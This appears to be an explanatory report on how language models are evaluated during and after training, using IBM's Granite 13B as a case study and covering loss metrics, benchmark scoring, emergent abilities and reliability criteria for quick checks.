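# Staged evaluation of foundation models during and after training

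## What is tested at each point in a model's development

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that other people then adapt to many tasks. Foundation models for language read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model processes hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently, but the developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. That happens in post-training, which covers all training after pretraining: supervised fine-tuning on example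 answers, training on human preferences, reinforcement learning and safety training.

Developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions and a rule for scoring the answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few solved examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, so developers can give every checkpoint the same questions and compare the results. In practice, they test the model on a small set of questions often and a large set rarely.

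### Why the tests come in stages

Cost is the plainer reason. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that running a broad benchmark on a single model costs more than $10,000 or takes more than 4,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The benchmark they studied, HELM, has a core of 16 test scenarios and 65,000 questions. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) repeats the 4,000 GPU-hour figure, but both papers take it from the original HELM paper, so it is a single estimate dating from 2022 and is now old.

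Evaluating a model at many checkpoints can take a lot of compute. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) covers 10 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, 14 of Apertus 8B and 45 of Prelude 9B, three openly available models. At 4,000 GPU-hours each, 45 evaluations would take 180,000 GPU-hours. IBM used about 270,000 to pretrain the first version of its Granite 13B model. The comparison is rough, since GPU-hours depend on hardware and model size, but it makes plausible the remark by Perlitz and colleagues that evaluating checkpoints may take more compute than pretraining. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), a study of six models during pretraining, covers 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark, which required scoring over 13 million individual answers.

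A developer could also shorten the tests instead of postponing them. Perlitz and colleagues found that a tenfold cut in the number of questions left HELM's ranking of models nearly unchanged, whereas a different choice of datasets could easily alter it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on more efficient evaluation and reports that on several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20 percent of the questions give results close to those of the full set. How far a test can be shortened depends on what the developer wants to know. Ling and colleagues point out that methods that stop testing once a comparison is settled can need almost the whole benchmark when two models are close. These methods may therefore save little when a developer compares neighbouring checkpoints of one training run, which are about as close as two models get.

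The frequent checks are worthwhile because the training run is expensive. In the *IBM Transparency Report*, a set of answers to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, IBM says the final training run of a later and smaller model, Granite 3.0 8B, took 120 days and 832,102 GPU-hours. IBM puts the cost of the final pretraining run at about $2 million. A team that discovers on day 20 that such a run has gone wrong, and stops it, can save 100 days of computing.

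The other reason for staging is that some properties, most clearly refusal, do not exist until late in development. A base model that receives a harmful request may answer it, continue with more requests of the same kind, or write something unrelated. Since refusal training has not started, evaluators would learn very little about the finished product by measuring its refusal rate in the middle of pretraining. Similarly, IBM told Stanford CRFM that it does not measure risk before safety fine-tuning because a base model cannot yet follow instructions and so does not suit benchmarks meant for post-trained models.

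Stanford CRFM accepted that explanation and awarded IBM the point for disclosure. But CRFM's sample answer for developers includes attack success rates (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) from both before and after safety measures, so the center evidently considers the earlier measurement possible. The absence of refusal in base models is a reason to postpone tests of refusal, but a much weaker reason to postpone other safety tests. In one bias test that IBM has used, for example, the model continues the opening of a Wikipedia entry and a program scores the continuation. Base models are built to continue text, so the format of this test doesn't require post-training.

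### Four parts of a stage, and the Granite 13B case

Each stage of testing has a trigger, a model version, a test method and a decision that the result informs. The trigger may be a number of training tokens or the end of a training phase. The version may be a checkpoint, the base model or one of several post-trained variants. The test method includes the datasets, prompts, settings and scoring rule. The decision may be to continue, change something, run a fuller test or release the model. Readers can easily credit a score to the wrong model if the version isn't reported, and a score that informs no decision helps document the model more than it helps control its development.

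IBM's Granite 13B is a good example because its technical report, IBM Research's *Granite Foundation Models* (2024), lists the tests for each phase and includes scores measured during training. The example is dated, since IBM first published the report in September 2023 and last updated it on May 31, 2024. The model has 13 billion weights. IBM trained its second version on 2.5 trillion tokens and the later Granite 3 8B on 12 trillion.

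| Trigger | Version | Instrument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 billion tokens of pretraining | Checkpoints of the base model | 12 light public benchmarks, zero-shot and few-shot | Check that knowledge is advancing; no threshold given |
| End of training | Instruction-following and chat variants | 8 private customer tasks, with a library of prompt templates | None given |
| End of training | Base model and both variants | 10 public finance benchmarks | None given |
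| End of training | Instruction-following and chat variants | 3 tests of bias and harmful answers | None given |

The last column is nearly empty. IBM Research explains that the light benchmarks confirm that the base model's knowledge is growing during training, but does not say what would have happened if the scores had stalled, or how long a stall would have had to last to prompt a response. Outsiders can work out when the tests were run, but not the rules for acting on the results.

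### The checkpoint scores

The twelve light benchmarks come from the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI. They cover question answering, sentence completion, common sense, reading comprehension and a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. The score is the average accuracy across the twelve, in percent. IBM Research gives these results for the first version of the base model:

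| Training tokens (billions) | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.0 | 53.3 |
| 200 | 50.8 | 55.2 |
| 300 | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| 400 | 52.9 | 57.1 |
| 500 | 55.6 | 57.8 |
| 600 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| 700 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| 800 | 56.5 | 59.9 |
| 900 | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 1,000 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

Between 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens, the zero-shot average rose by 9.5 points and the few-shot average by 7.7. More than two thirds of the zero-shot gain came by 500 billion tokens. Random guessing would score roughly 31 percent on this mix if all twelve benchmarks counted equally, because four offer two options per question, seven usually offer four, and one asks for a missing word. The model had therefore made most of its final improvement over random guessing by the first checkpoint.

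The few-shot average rises at every step, which fits IBM Research's description of the improvement as steady, but the zero-shot average falls twice, from 53.7 to 52.9 between 300 and 400 billion tokens and from 56.8 to 56.5 between 700 and 800 billion. The few-shot average rose by 1.0 and 0.6 points over the same intervals. Both averages use the same datasets and differ only in the prompt, so a real loss of knowledge is not the most likely explanation. The model may have become temporarily worse at working out a task without examples, or the movement may be noise. It is also unclear whether the score at 400 billion tokens is unusually low or the score at 300 billion is unusually high, since each lies almost two points from the midpoint of its two neighbours. IBM gives no margins of error that would help to decide. Stopping the run at 400 billion tokens because of that dip would have missed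 a further gain of 5.6 points.

The curve supports the modest conclusion that, over the whole stretch, the run was working and the model was getting better at short questions of this kind. The average does not show which benchmarks improved and which stayed flat. There is also no reference curve from an earlier run, so a reader cannot tell whether the scores rose as fast as they should have.

The curve also covers only the first version of the model, ending at 1 trillion tokens, whereas the later customer, finance and safety scores are for the second version. IBM continued pretraining to 2.5 trillion tokens on a mixture that included six new datasets, five of them financial, and built the second-version variants from the result. IBM published no checkpoint scores for those additional 1.5 trillion tokens, although it describes running the light tests every 100 billion tokens during training.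 The published Granite 13B results therefore don't show whether a rising checkpoint curve led to a better finished model.

### The tests after training

IBM Research used private datasets for the customer tasks: four classification tasks (sentiment, emotion, tone and contract clauses), two tasks of extracting names and other items from text, and two summarization tasks. The team ran every model with a library of prompt templates, which are fixed wordings with a slot for each question, and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses each token. They took each model's highest score on each task and averaged these scores by type of task. On that measure, the Granite chat model scored about the same as Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size, except in classification, and higher than the other models compared.

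The maximum measures how well a customer could do with the best prompt. A customer with an ordinary prompt should expect worse results, and the published averages do not show how much worse.

IBM used a different procedure for the ten finance benchmarks. It extended the HELM software to run them and gave every model the same solved examples. For three of the ten, the team tried several wordings and again kept each model's best result. The comparison includes the base model and its two post-trained variants, so it shows how post-training changed particular skills. On a benchmark that asks models to rank answers to insurance questions, the base model scored 0.183, the instruction-following variant 0.605 and the chat variant 0.613. On KPI-Edgar, which asks for performance figures from company filings, the base model scored 0.368, the instruction-following variant 0.295 and the chat variant 0.504.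 No test of the base model could have predicted that one variant would get worse at this task while the other improved, which is a practical reason to test each version separately.

Some of the finance scores call for caution. On Earnings Call Transcripts, a task with two possible labels, seven of the eleven models have exactly the same score, 0.411. Models as different as Granite, Llama 2 and Google's FLAN-UL2 are unlikely to match to three decimals through skill. More likely, each of the seven gave one label to every transcript instead of engaging with the task. Part of this test may also have been in Granite's pretraining data, though the published description doesn't give enough detail to tell whether it was. IBM Research describes one dataset added for the second round of pretraining in nearly the same words as this benchmark, as earnings call transcripts with the related stock prices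 and the sector index, and none of the nine steps IBM used to prepare its training data removes test questions.

Reported scores can also be wrong because of mistakes. According to its change log, IBM replaced the scores on two finance benchmarks in November 2023 after finding a bug in HELM's ranking metric, corrected the results of a safety test in March 2024, and corrected the finance results again in May 2024. Such errors go unnoticed until someone recomputes the scores, and they matter much more when a release depends on the result.

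### Harmfulness, robustness and privacy

Of these three, IBM measured harmfulness properly, in a safety stage with three parts. BOLD, the Wikipedia test, uses a scoring program to compare the tone of the model's continuation with that of the original text; IBM used its gender and race portions. AttaQ is IBM's own set of questions written to provoke harmful answers on subjects such as violence, deception and substance abuse, and a second model rates how harmless each reply is. SocialStigmaQA consists of requests for advice about social situations involving a person with a stigmatized attribute, such as facial scars, and measures how often the attribute turns an acceptable answer into a biased one. IBM ran the AttaQ questions with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request), and the prompt changed the scores substantially.

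IBM tested privacy only in part. Personal information is one of the AttaQ categories, and one of IBM's published sample exchanges shows the model declining to give an actress's home address. This tests whether the model refuses inappropriate requests for personal information. It does not establish whether a cleverer request could extract names, addresses or whole passages that the model memorized from its training data, and IBM published no measurement of that.

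IBM reports no results for robustness. Its risk catalogue lists altered inputs that cause wrong outputs, prompt injection (text that forces the model into a different task), prompt leaking and jailbreaking, but gives no scores for any of them. IBM also added noise during fine-tuning, partly to help the model cope with stray spaces in a prompt, but reported no test of whether this worked. IBM may have tried these attacks without publishing the results, but an outside reader has no scores from which to judge the model's robustness. IBM calls benchmarks a limited approach to revealing social harms and urges customers who train the model further to do their own safety testing.

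### How IBM's process has changed

In 2023 and 2024 IBM ran its tests through an internal system called FM-eval. IBM Research's undated article *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes a later framework, SAGE, which runs many separate evaluation programs in parallel through one interface and gathers the results in one report. FM-eval could already run outside programs in parallel, so SAGE looks more like a consolidation than a new method. The article gives no schedule for testing checkpoints.

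The tests themselves have changed more. For the finished Granite 4.2 models, IBM publishes scores on software repair, work in a computer terminal, tool use and competition mathematics. Of the twelve light benchmarks, only MMLU remains, in a harder version. IBM now also tests its models against deliberate attack. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* describes red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, using single prompts and conversations that adapt to the model's replies. IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne* reports a jailbreak success rate of 0.03 percent on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. That figure is for a Granite model combined with Guardian, a separate model that screens for harmful content, so it does not show how the Granite model would do alone.

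The timetable IBM gave Stanford CRFM is more detailed than the one for Granite 13B. Between 2 and 6 trillion tokens into training, developers branch off early checkpoints for preliminary evaluation. If these perform well, IBM gives them to internal staff for testing, development and early red teaming, while the main run continues until it reaches its target performance. The final evaluations and red teaming take place during internal testing before launch. IBM has also filled in part of the column that was empty in 2024, stating that it does not release a model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ until the model's safety improves.

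## How a checkpoint is scored during pretraining

IBM ran its light benchmarks on Granite 13B every 100 billion tokens. The training program computes the loss at every step to adjust the weights, so tracking it takes less extra compute than running benchmarks. A base model's benchmark scores mostly come from the same probabilities as the loss.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually comes next. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average over all positions:

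$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. Training loss is the average loss per token over the text the model is currently learning from. Held-out loss (or validation loss) is the same average over text that the developer keeps out of the training data.

Perplexity is $e^{L}$, which is the loss $L$ expressed on a different scale. A loss of 2.2 gives a perplexity of about 9, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

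Both numbers depend on how the model cuts text into tokens, since longer tokens are harder to predict. Bits per byte removes most of this dependence by spreading the total loss over the $B$ bytes of the text and converting it to base 2:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \cdot T}{B \ln 2}$$

Suppose one model has a loss of 2.2 nats per token with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, and another has a loss of 1.8 nats per token with tokens that average 3.5 bytes. The first model's loss is 0.71 bits per byte and the second's is 0.74, so the first predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Checkpoints from a single run share a tokenizer, so their losses per token can be compared directly.

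In a healthy run the training loss falls fast, then slowly, with some jitter. If it climbs and stays high, the run has diverged, often because the updates to the weights are too large. A spike is a temporary jump in the loss, which a batch of corrupted text can cause. Duplicated documents can push the training loss suspiciously low. To find out which kind of text is responsible for a change in the held-out loss, developers track code, mathematics, books and web pages separately. A change in one type may not show up in the overall loss. For example, if code makes up 5 percent of the held-out tokens, a 0.01 fall in the loss on everything else cancels out a 0.19 rise in the loss on code.

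Held-out loss matters most when a developer trains on the same text repeatedly. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for many passes over the same 1 billion tokens. With batches of 512 sequences, the training loss eventually fell below that of a run with batches of 64, but the held-out loss stayed higher and in the end began to rise. The best held-out loss was 3.124 (perplexity 22.7) with the large batches and 2.977 (perplexity 19.6) with the small ones, so a developer who looked only at training loss would have chosen the worse run. To reduce noise, Min measured held-out loss on 100 million tokens, compared with 4 million and 10 million in two earlier studies.

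The pretraining loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens in a web page have nothing to do with arithmetic or chemistry, so a model can get much better at either with little effect on the loss. The choice of text matters too. In *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026), small models trained only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, scored at chance on two common benchmarks. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that the loss on the answer to a test question has the same formula as the pretraining loss but is a different quantity, because it covers only that answer and not the whole training mixture. Developers therefore need benchmarks as well as the loss. Whether a low loss predicts a good finished model is a separate question.

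### How a base model answers a multiple-choice question

Since a base model may follow an exam question with another question, the evaluation program doesn't wait for the model to write an answer. It attaches each possible answer to the question in turn and reads off how probable the model finds that continuation. In the notation of *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, the score of answer $a_i$ after the prompt $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

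$$\ell_i = \sum_{j} \ln P(a_i^{j} \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

The program then picks the answer with the highest score. For example, a question might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis and offer the answers "oxygen" and "carbon dioxide". Using invented numbers, suppose the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.10. It gives "carbon" 0.12 and, after "carbon", gives "dioxide" 0.80, so "carbon dioxide" has a probability of 0.096.

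| Score | oxygen | carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −2.30 | −2.34 |
| Sum divided by number of characters | −0.38 | −0.17 |
| Probability of the answer without the question | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Sum minus log-probability without the question | 4.61 | 5.48 |

Oxygen scores highest under the plain sum, which penalizes long answers because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Dividing by the number of characters corrects for length, and carbon dioxide then scores highest. The last row uses normalization by pointwise mutual information, which corrects for phrases that are common in any context. It subtracts each answer's log-probability without the question, leaving only what the question adds. Carbon dioxide also scores highest this way, but the two corrections can favor different answers. Dividing by length can favor a long wrong answer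 if its later words are easy to predict from its first, as "dioxide" is from "carbon".

The prompt can present the same question in three formats. The cloze format contains only the question, and the program scores the full text of each answer. This works for questions that make sense without the alternatives but fails on ones such as "Which of these is heaviest?". The lettered format lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the program scores only the letters. Answer length no longer affects the score, but the model has to connect the answer to its letter, and a small model or early checkpoint may have learned the fact and still fail to do this. The hybrid format lists the answers without letters and scores their full text, so the model can compare the alternatives without producing a label. Which format gives the clearest signal depends on the size of the model.

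### From answer scores to a benchmark score

Write $s_i$ for the score of answer $i$ after any normalization and $i^*$ for the correct answer. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* defines three metrics, each of which the program averages over all questions:

- Accuracy is 1 if $s_{i^*}$ is the highest score and 0 otherwise.
- Conditional answer probability is $e^{s_{i^*}} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$, the correct answer's share among the listed answers.
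- Answer probability is $e^{s_{i^*}}$, with no comparison to the other answers.

The last two are true probabilities only when the program uses the plain sum. With the correction for common phrases, the "answer probability" of carbon dioxide in the example above would be 240.

Accuracy ignores a good deal of learning. Consider a question with four answers, where one wrong answer keeps a probability of 0.35 throughout and the other two stay at 0.10 each:

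| Checkpoint | Answer probability | Conditional answer probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Later | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Next | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1 |

The right answer becomes six times as probable between the early and the later checkpoint, but accuracy stays at zero. When that probability rises by a further 0.06, accuracy goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over a whole benchmark softens these jumps, because the model's answers to different questions usually change from wrong to right at different times. The average jumps only if many answers change within a short stretch of training.

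### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic is central to a dispute over whether models acquire abilities suddenly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported a jump in arithmetic performance between a version with 13 billion weights and one with 175 billion. Other researchers collected similar cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extending the trend from the smaller models. If such abilities exist, they are a problem for monitoring, because a developer cannot tell from a flat curve that an ability is about to appear.

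*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring produces most of these jumps. The argument assumes that loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability $p$ of getting a single token right rises smoothly. If an answer of $k$ tokens counts only when every token is right, accuracy is about $p^{k}$. For a five-token answer, $p = 0.5$ gives an accuracy of 3 percent, $p = 0.7$ gives 17 percent and $p = 0.9$ gives 59 percent. The expected number of wrong tokens, $k(1-p)$, falls evenly over the same range, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The accuracy formula treats errors in different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is untrue.

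They tested the idea on multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers, using models of the GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance instead of accuracy, the jump became a gradual improvement. Token edit distance counts the token changes needed to reach the right answer. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were right more often than chance. An accuracy of one in a thousand is too low to measure with 100 questions, so some of the apparent zeros had been small positive accuracies. However, OpenAI offered only four model sizes at the time, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, so the results can't rule out a sharp change within that gap.

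Their other evidence comes from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified there appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Changing only the metric is a better test, and when they scored LaMDA, a Google model, with the Brier score instead, its jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up, over all listed answers, the squared difference between the probability the model assigned and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), so lower is better. In the four-answer example above, it improves from 1.24 to 0.62 while accuracy stays at zero.

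Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and mathematical word problems in both languages, all three models scored at chance until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained. The Brier score did improve somewhat before that point, but a model can achieve this just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. Learning the exam format doesn't seem to explain the turning point either, since the same models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The threshold of 2.2 depends on the tokenizer and training text, so it wouldn't carry over to a run with different ones.

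Token edit distance scores a sum with one wrong digit as nearly right, even though the answer is useless to someone who needs the sum. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, on a word-unscrambling task, the measure hardly separates easy questions from hard ones and is only weakly related to the share of exact answers.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, limits the original argument. It covers five model families and follows each question from the log-probability of the correct answer to the final accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the log-probability tracked training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. When the correct answer's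 probability was measured as a share of the total for all listed answers, that held for only about 40 percent, because the share also depends on the wrong answers, whose probabilities change less regularly during training. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation, so a continuous metric shows progress earlier but does not necessarily make it predictable.

Some discontinuities also remain when the metric is changed. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), notes that training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of accuracy, uses continuous measurements inside the model instead, and still finds abrupt changes. The metric explanation is convincing for GPT-3's arithmetic and for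 much of BIG-Bench, but Du's results are good evidence that it doesn't explain every case. During a run, it helps to plot the probability of the right answer next to accuracy, because a rise in probability shows that the model is improving even when accuracy is flat. If both are flat, the model may still start to improve later, as Du's did on MMLU.

### Mathematics and code

Scoring listed answers doesn't work well for a programming task, because many different programs are correct and a model may give the reference solution a low probability just because of its variable names. The evaluation program instead has the model write an answer, then compares the final number with the correct one for a mathematics problem or runs the code against tests. Solved examples in the prompt show a base model what form the answer should take. HumanEval, a set of Python problems, doesn't need them because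 each prompt is the beginning of a function, which the model only has to continue.

The program can take the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per question, or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Random drawing makes it possible to sample several answers and estimate how often the model succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, pass@1 is $c/n$. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and the usual estimate, which goes back to a 2021 paper on code models by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, is

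$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 8, pass@1 is 0.25, pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 = 0.79$ and pass@8 is 1. Computing pass@4 as $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4 = 0.68$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. A high pass@k is useful to someone who can check the answers automatically and keep a correct one, but a user who asks only once gets a correct answer at the pass@1 rate.

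The result also depends on the prompt and the sampling settings. *No Second Run* (2026) tracks HumanEval scores through pretraining under several protocols and keeps the highest, warning that any single protocol can understate what a base model has learned. As with IBM's best-prompt scores, this maximum tends to rise with the number of protocols tried.

### What the checks cost to run

Checks that take more compute are run less often. Each training step computes the training loss. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* computes held-out loss on 160 fixed batches every 100 steps, or every five to six minutes at about 3.3 seconds a step. It runs benchmarks only on the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Running benchmarks every 43 billion tokens, as Du does, gives about 70 results over a run of 3 trillion tokens.

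Tests that require generated answers are by far the slowest. The model can process all the tokens of a listed answer at once, but it has to run 300 times in sequence to write a 300-token solution, and sampling eight solutions per question multiplies that work by eight.

Developers save a checkpoint and score the copy on other machines so that training can continue. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-weight Ling 2.0 models, describes a system that evaluates checkpoints as they appear and spreads large ones over several machines. It also stores the processed form of repeated prompts, which saves work because every question in a benchmark may begin with the same solved examples. The system cut evaluation time per checkpoint from days to hours, a reduction of more than two thirds compared with the open-source program it extends.

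Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, try to estimate a checkpoint's score without having it generate answers. They first have one checkpoint answer a set of training questions several times and record its pass@1 on each. Then they train a probe, a small network that takes in the model's internal activations while the model processes a question, to predict that pass@1. They use the probe to estimate the scores of later checkpoints. For the base model of OLMo 3 7B, this reduced the evaluation of a checkpoint from 47 minutes to 3. Preparing the probe took 8.4 hours, so the method saves time overall from the twelfth checkpoint. The speedup was larger for the reasoning version of the model, which writes long answers. The probe was 232 times as fast and made up for its preparation time of almost 115 hours after nine checkpoints.

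The probe's accuracy is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues mainly report the probability that the probe ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong. This probability averaged 0.79 for the base model, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and a probe from an early checkpoint still reached 0.75 on the last one. But a probe could do well on this measure just by recognizing hard questions, which stay hard from one checkpoint to the next. A high value therefore may not mean that the probe can detect whether the average score has moved, which a developer needs to know.

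One experiment tests that directly. Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights:

| Checkpoint | Actual average score | Probe's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Moderate noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| Strong noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The model lost 20.5 points under strong noise, but the probe registered a loss of only 6, while its ability to rank questions barely changed (0.79 before, 0.76 after). Liu and colleagues recommend the probe as a warning of substantial damage that takes little compute. That seems fair, but a developer who relied on its estimates would badly underestimate the damage.

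They also compare the probe with testing on fewer questions. On MMLU, the probe's estimate of the full score was off by 1.6 points, while the estimate from a random 2 percent of the questions was off by 3.2. They chose 2 percent to match the compute a probe needs when it is used on 50 checkpoints. That leaves about 280 questions for MMLU, but only about one of the 64 HumanEval problems in their test set. Perlitz and colleagues found that cutting HELM to a tenth of its questions hardly changed its rankings. For a developer who can run a tenth of the questions, doing so is simpler than using a probe and still tests what the model writes.

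## Which quick checks give a reliable signal

The same checkpoint can get very different scores depending on the benchmark, the answer format and the metric, so developers have to test whether a quick check is reliable. They run it on models whose training history they know and see whether its scores rise during training, exceed chance and rank the models in a stable order. They usually need such a check to choose training data. A team trains several small models that differ only in their data, compares the scores, and then trains an expensive large model on the data that did best. If the check is misleading, the team may train the large model on worse data.

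### Three criteria for selecting tasks

For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. They compared ways of cleaning the text by training models with 1.46 billion weights in nine test languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Many languages lack well-established benchmarks, so they first screened 197 candidate tasks against numerical criteria and kept 84.

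Monotonicity measures how steadily the score rises during training. For a single model it is the Spearman rank correlation between training progress and score:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of checkpoints, and $d_i$ is the difference between checkpoint $i$'s rank in training order and its rank by score. A curve that rises at every checkpoint has $\rho = 1$. IBM's zero-shot curve for Granite 13B dipped twice in ten checkpoints and still has $\rho = 0.98$. Penedo and colleagues average $\rho$ over models trained on different datasets and require at least 0.5, which is a lenient threshold.

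Non-randomness measures how far the best model's final score exceeds guessing, in units of noise:

$$\text{non-randomness} = \frac{\max_m s_m - b}{\sigma}$$

For a quick check to give a reliable signal, the best model's final score must exceed the score from random guessing by at least three times the noise. To estimate the noise, Penedo and colleagues trained four models on unfiltered web text with different training seeds and took the standard deviation of their scores, averaged over the last five evaluations. If guessing scores 25 percent and the noise is 1.5 points, the best model must score at least 29.5 percent.

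Ranking consistency measures whether the models stay in the same order. It uses Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same $N$ models:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number of pairs in opposite order. Identical rankings give $\tau = 1$, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Penedo and colleagues average $\tau$ between consecutive checkpoints in the second half of training, because the order was very unstable before that.

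No reliable threshold for ranking consistency was found, so it was recorded but not used to select tasks. The Arabic version of Belebele, a reading test, therefore passed despite an average $\tau$ of 0.13, which means only about 57 percent of model pairs kept their order from one checkpoint to the next. A developer who compared two datasets on this task could easily see the winner change between checkpoints.

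The fourth requirement was a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20, except for tasks in which the model writes its own answer. *FineWeb2* defines this ratio as the average score of the four seed models divided by the standard deviation of their scores. It measures whether a score is repeatable, but not whether the task separates better models from worse ones. If every model scored about 50 percent on a task, with a standard deviation of half a point between seeds, the ratio would be 100, but the task would be useless for choosing between datasets.

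### Signal, noise and the choice of training data

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define the ratio in a way that fixes this. They evaluated several hundred models on 30 benchmarks, with model sizes from 60 million to 32 billion weights. Their signal is the gap between the best and worst of a group of models that used similar amounts of training compute, divided by the group's average score:

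$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

Their noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first number divided by the second. Two of their benchmarks have nearly the same signal and very different noise:

| | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.056 | 0.054 |
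| Noise | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5.6 | 13.5 |

The ratios are approximate because the published noise figures are rounded. If the average score on both benchmarks were 35 percent, scores from the best and worst training data would differ by about 2 points on either one. Scores would typically move by 0.35 points between late checkpoints on CommonsenseQA and by 0.14 on MMLU, so a half-point difference between two datasets would be much easier to detect on MMLU.

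Training with different seeds measures noise more directly, but each seed requires another training run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that fluctuated a lot between late checkpoints also varied a lot between starting weights ($R^2 = 0.82$) and between data orders ($R^2 = 0.86$). $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. A single run can therefore show a developer which benchmarks are noisy, at least for models of about this size. However, the fluctuation between checkpoints may not equal the difference two seeds would make.

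Five checkpoints give only a rough estimate of the noise. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, estimates from five checkpoints fell within 20 percent of the 30-checkpoint value less than half the time on most benchmarks. Estimates from 20 checkpoints did so at least 90 percent of the time on most benchmarks. The method also overstates noise if the model is still improving quickly. Granite 13B's last five zero-shot scores, taken 100 billion tokens apart, have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Most of that comes from the model improving, and subtracting a straight-line trend reduces it to 0.4.

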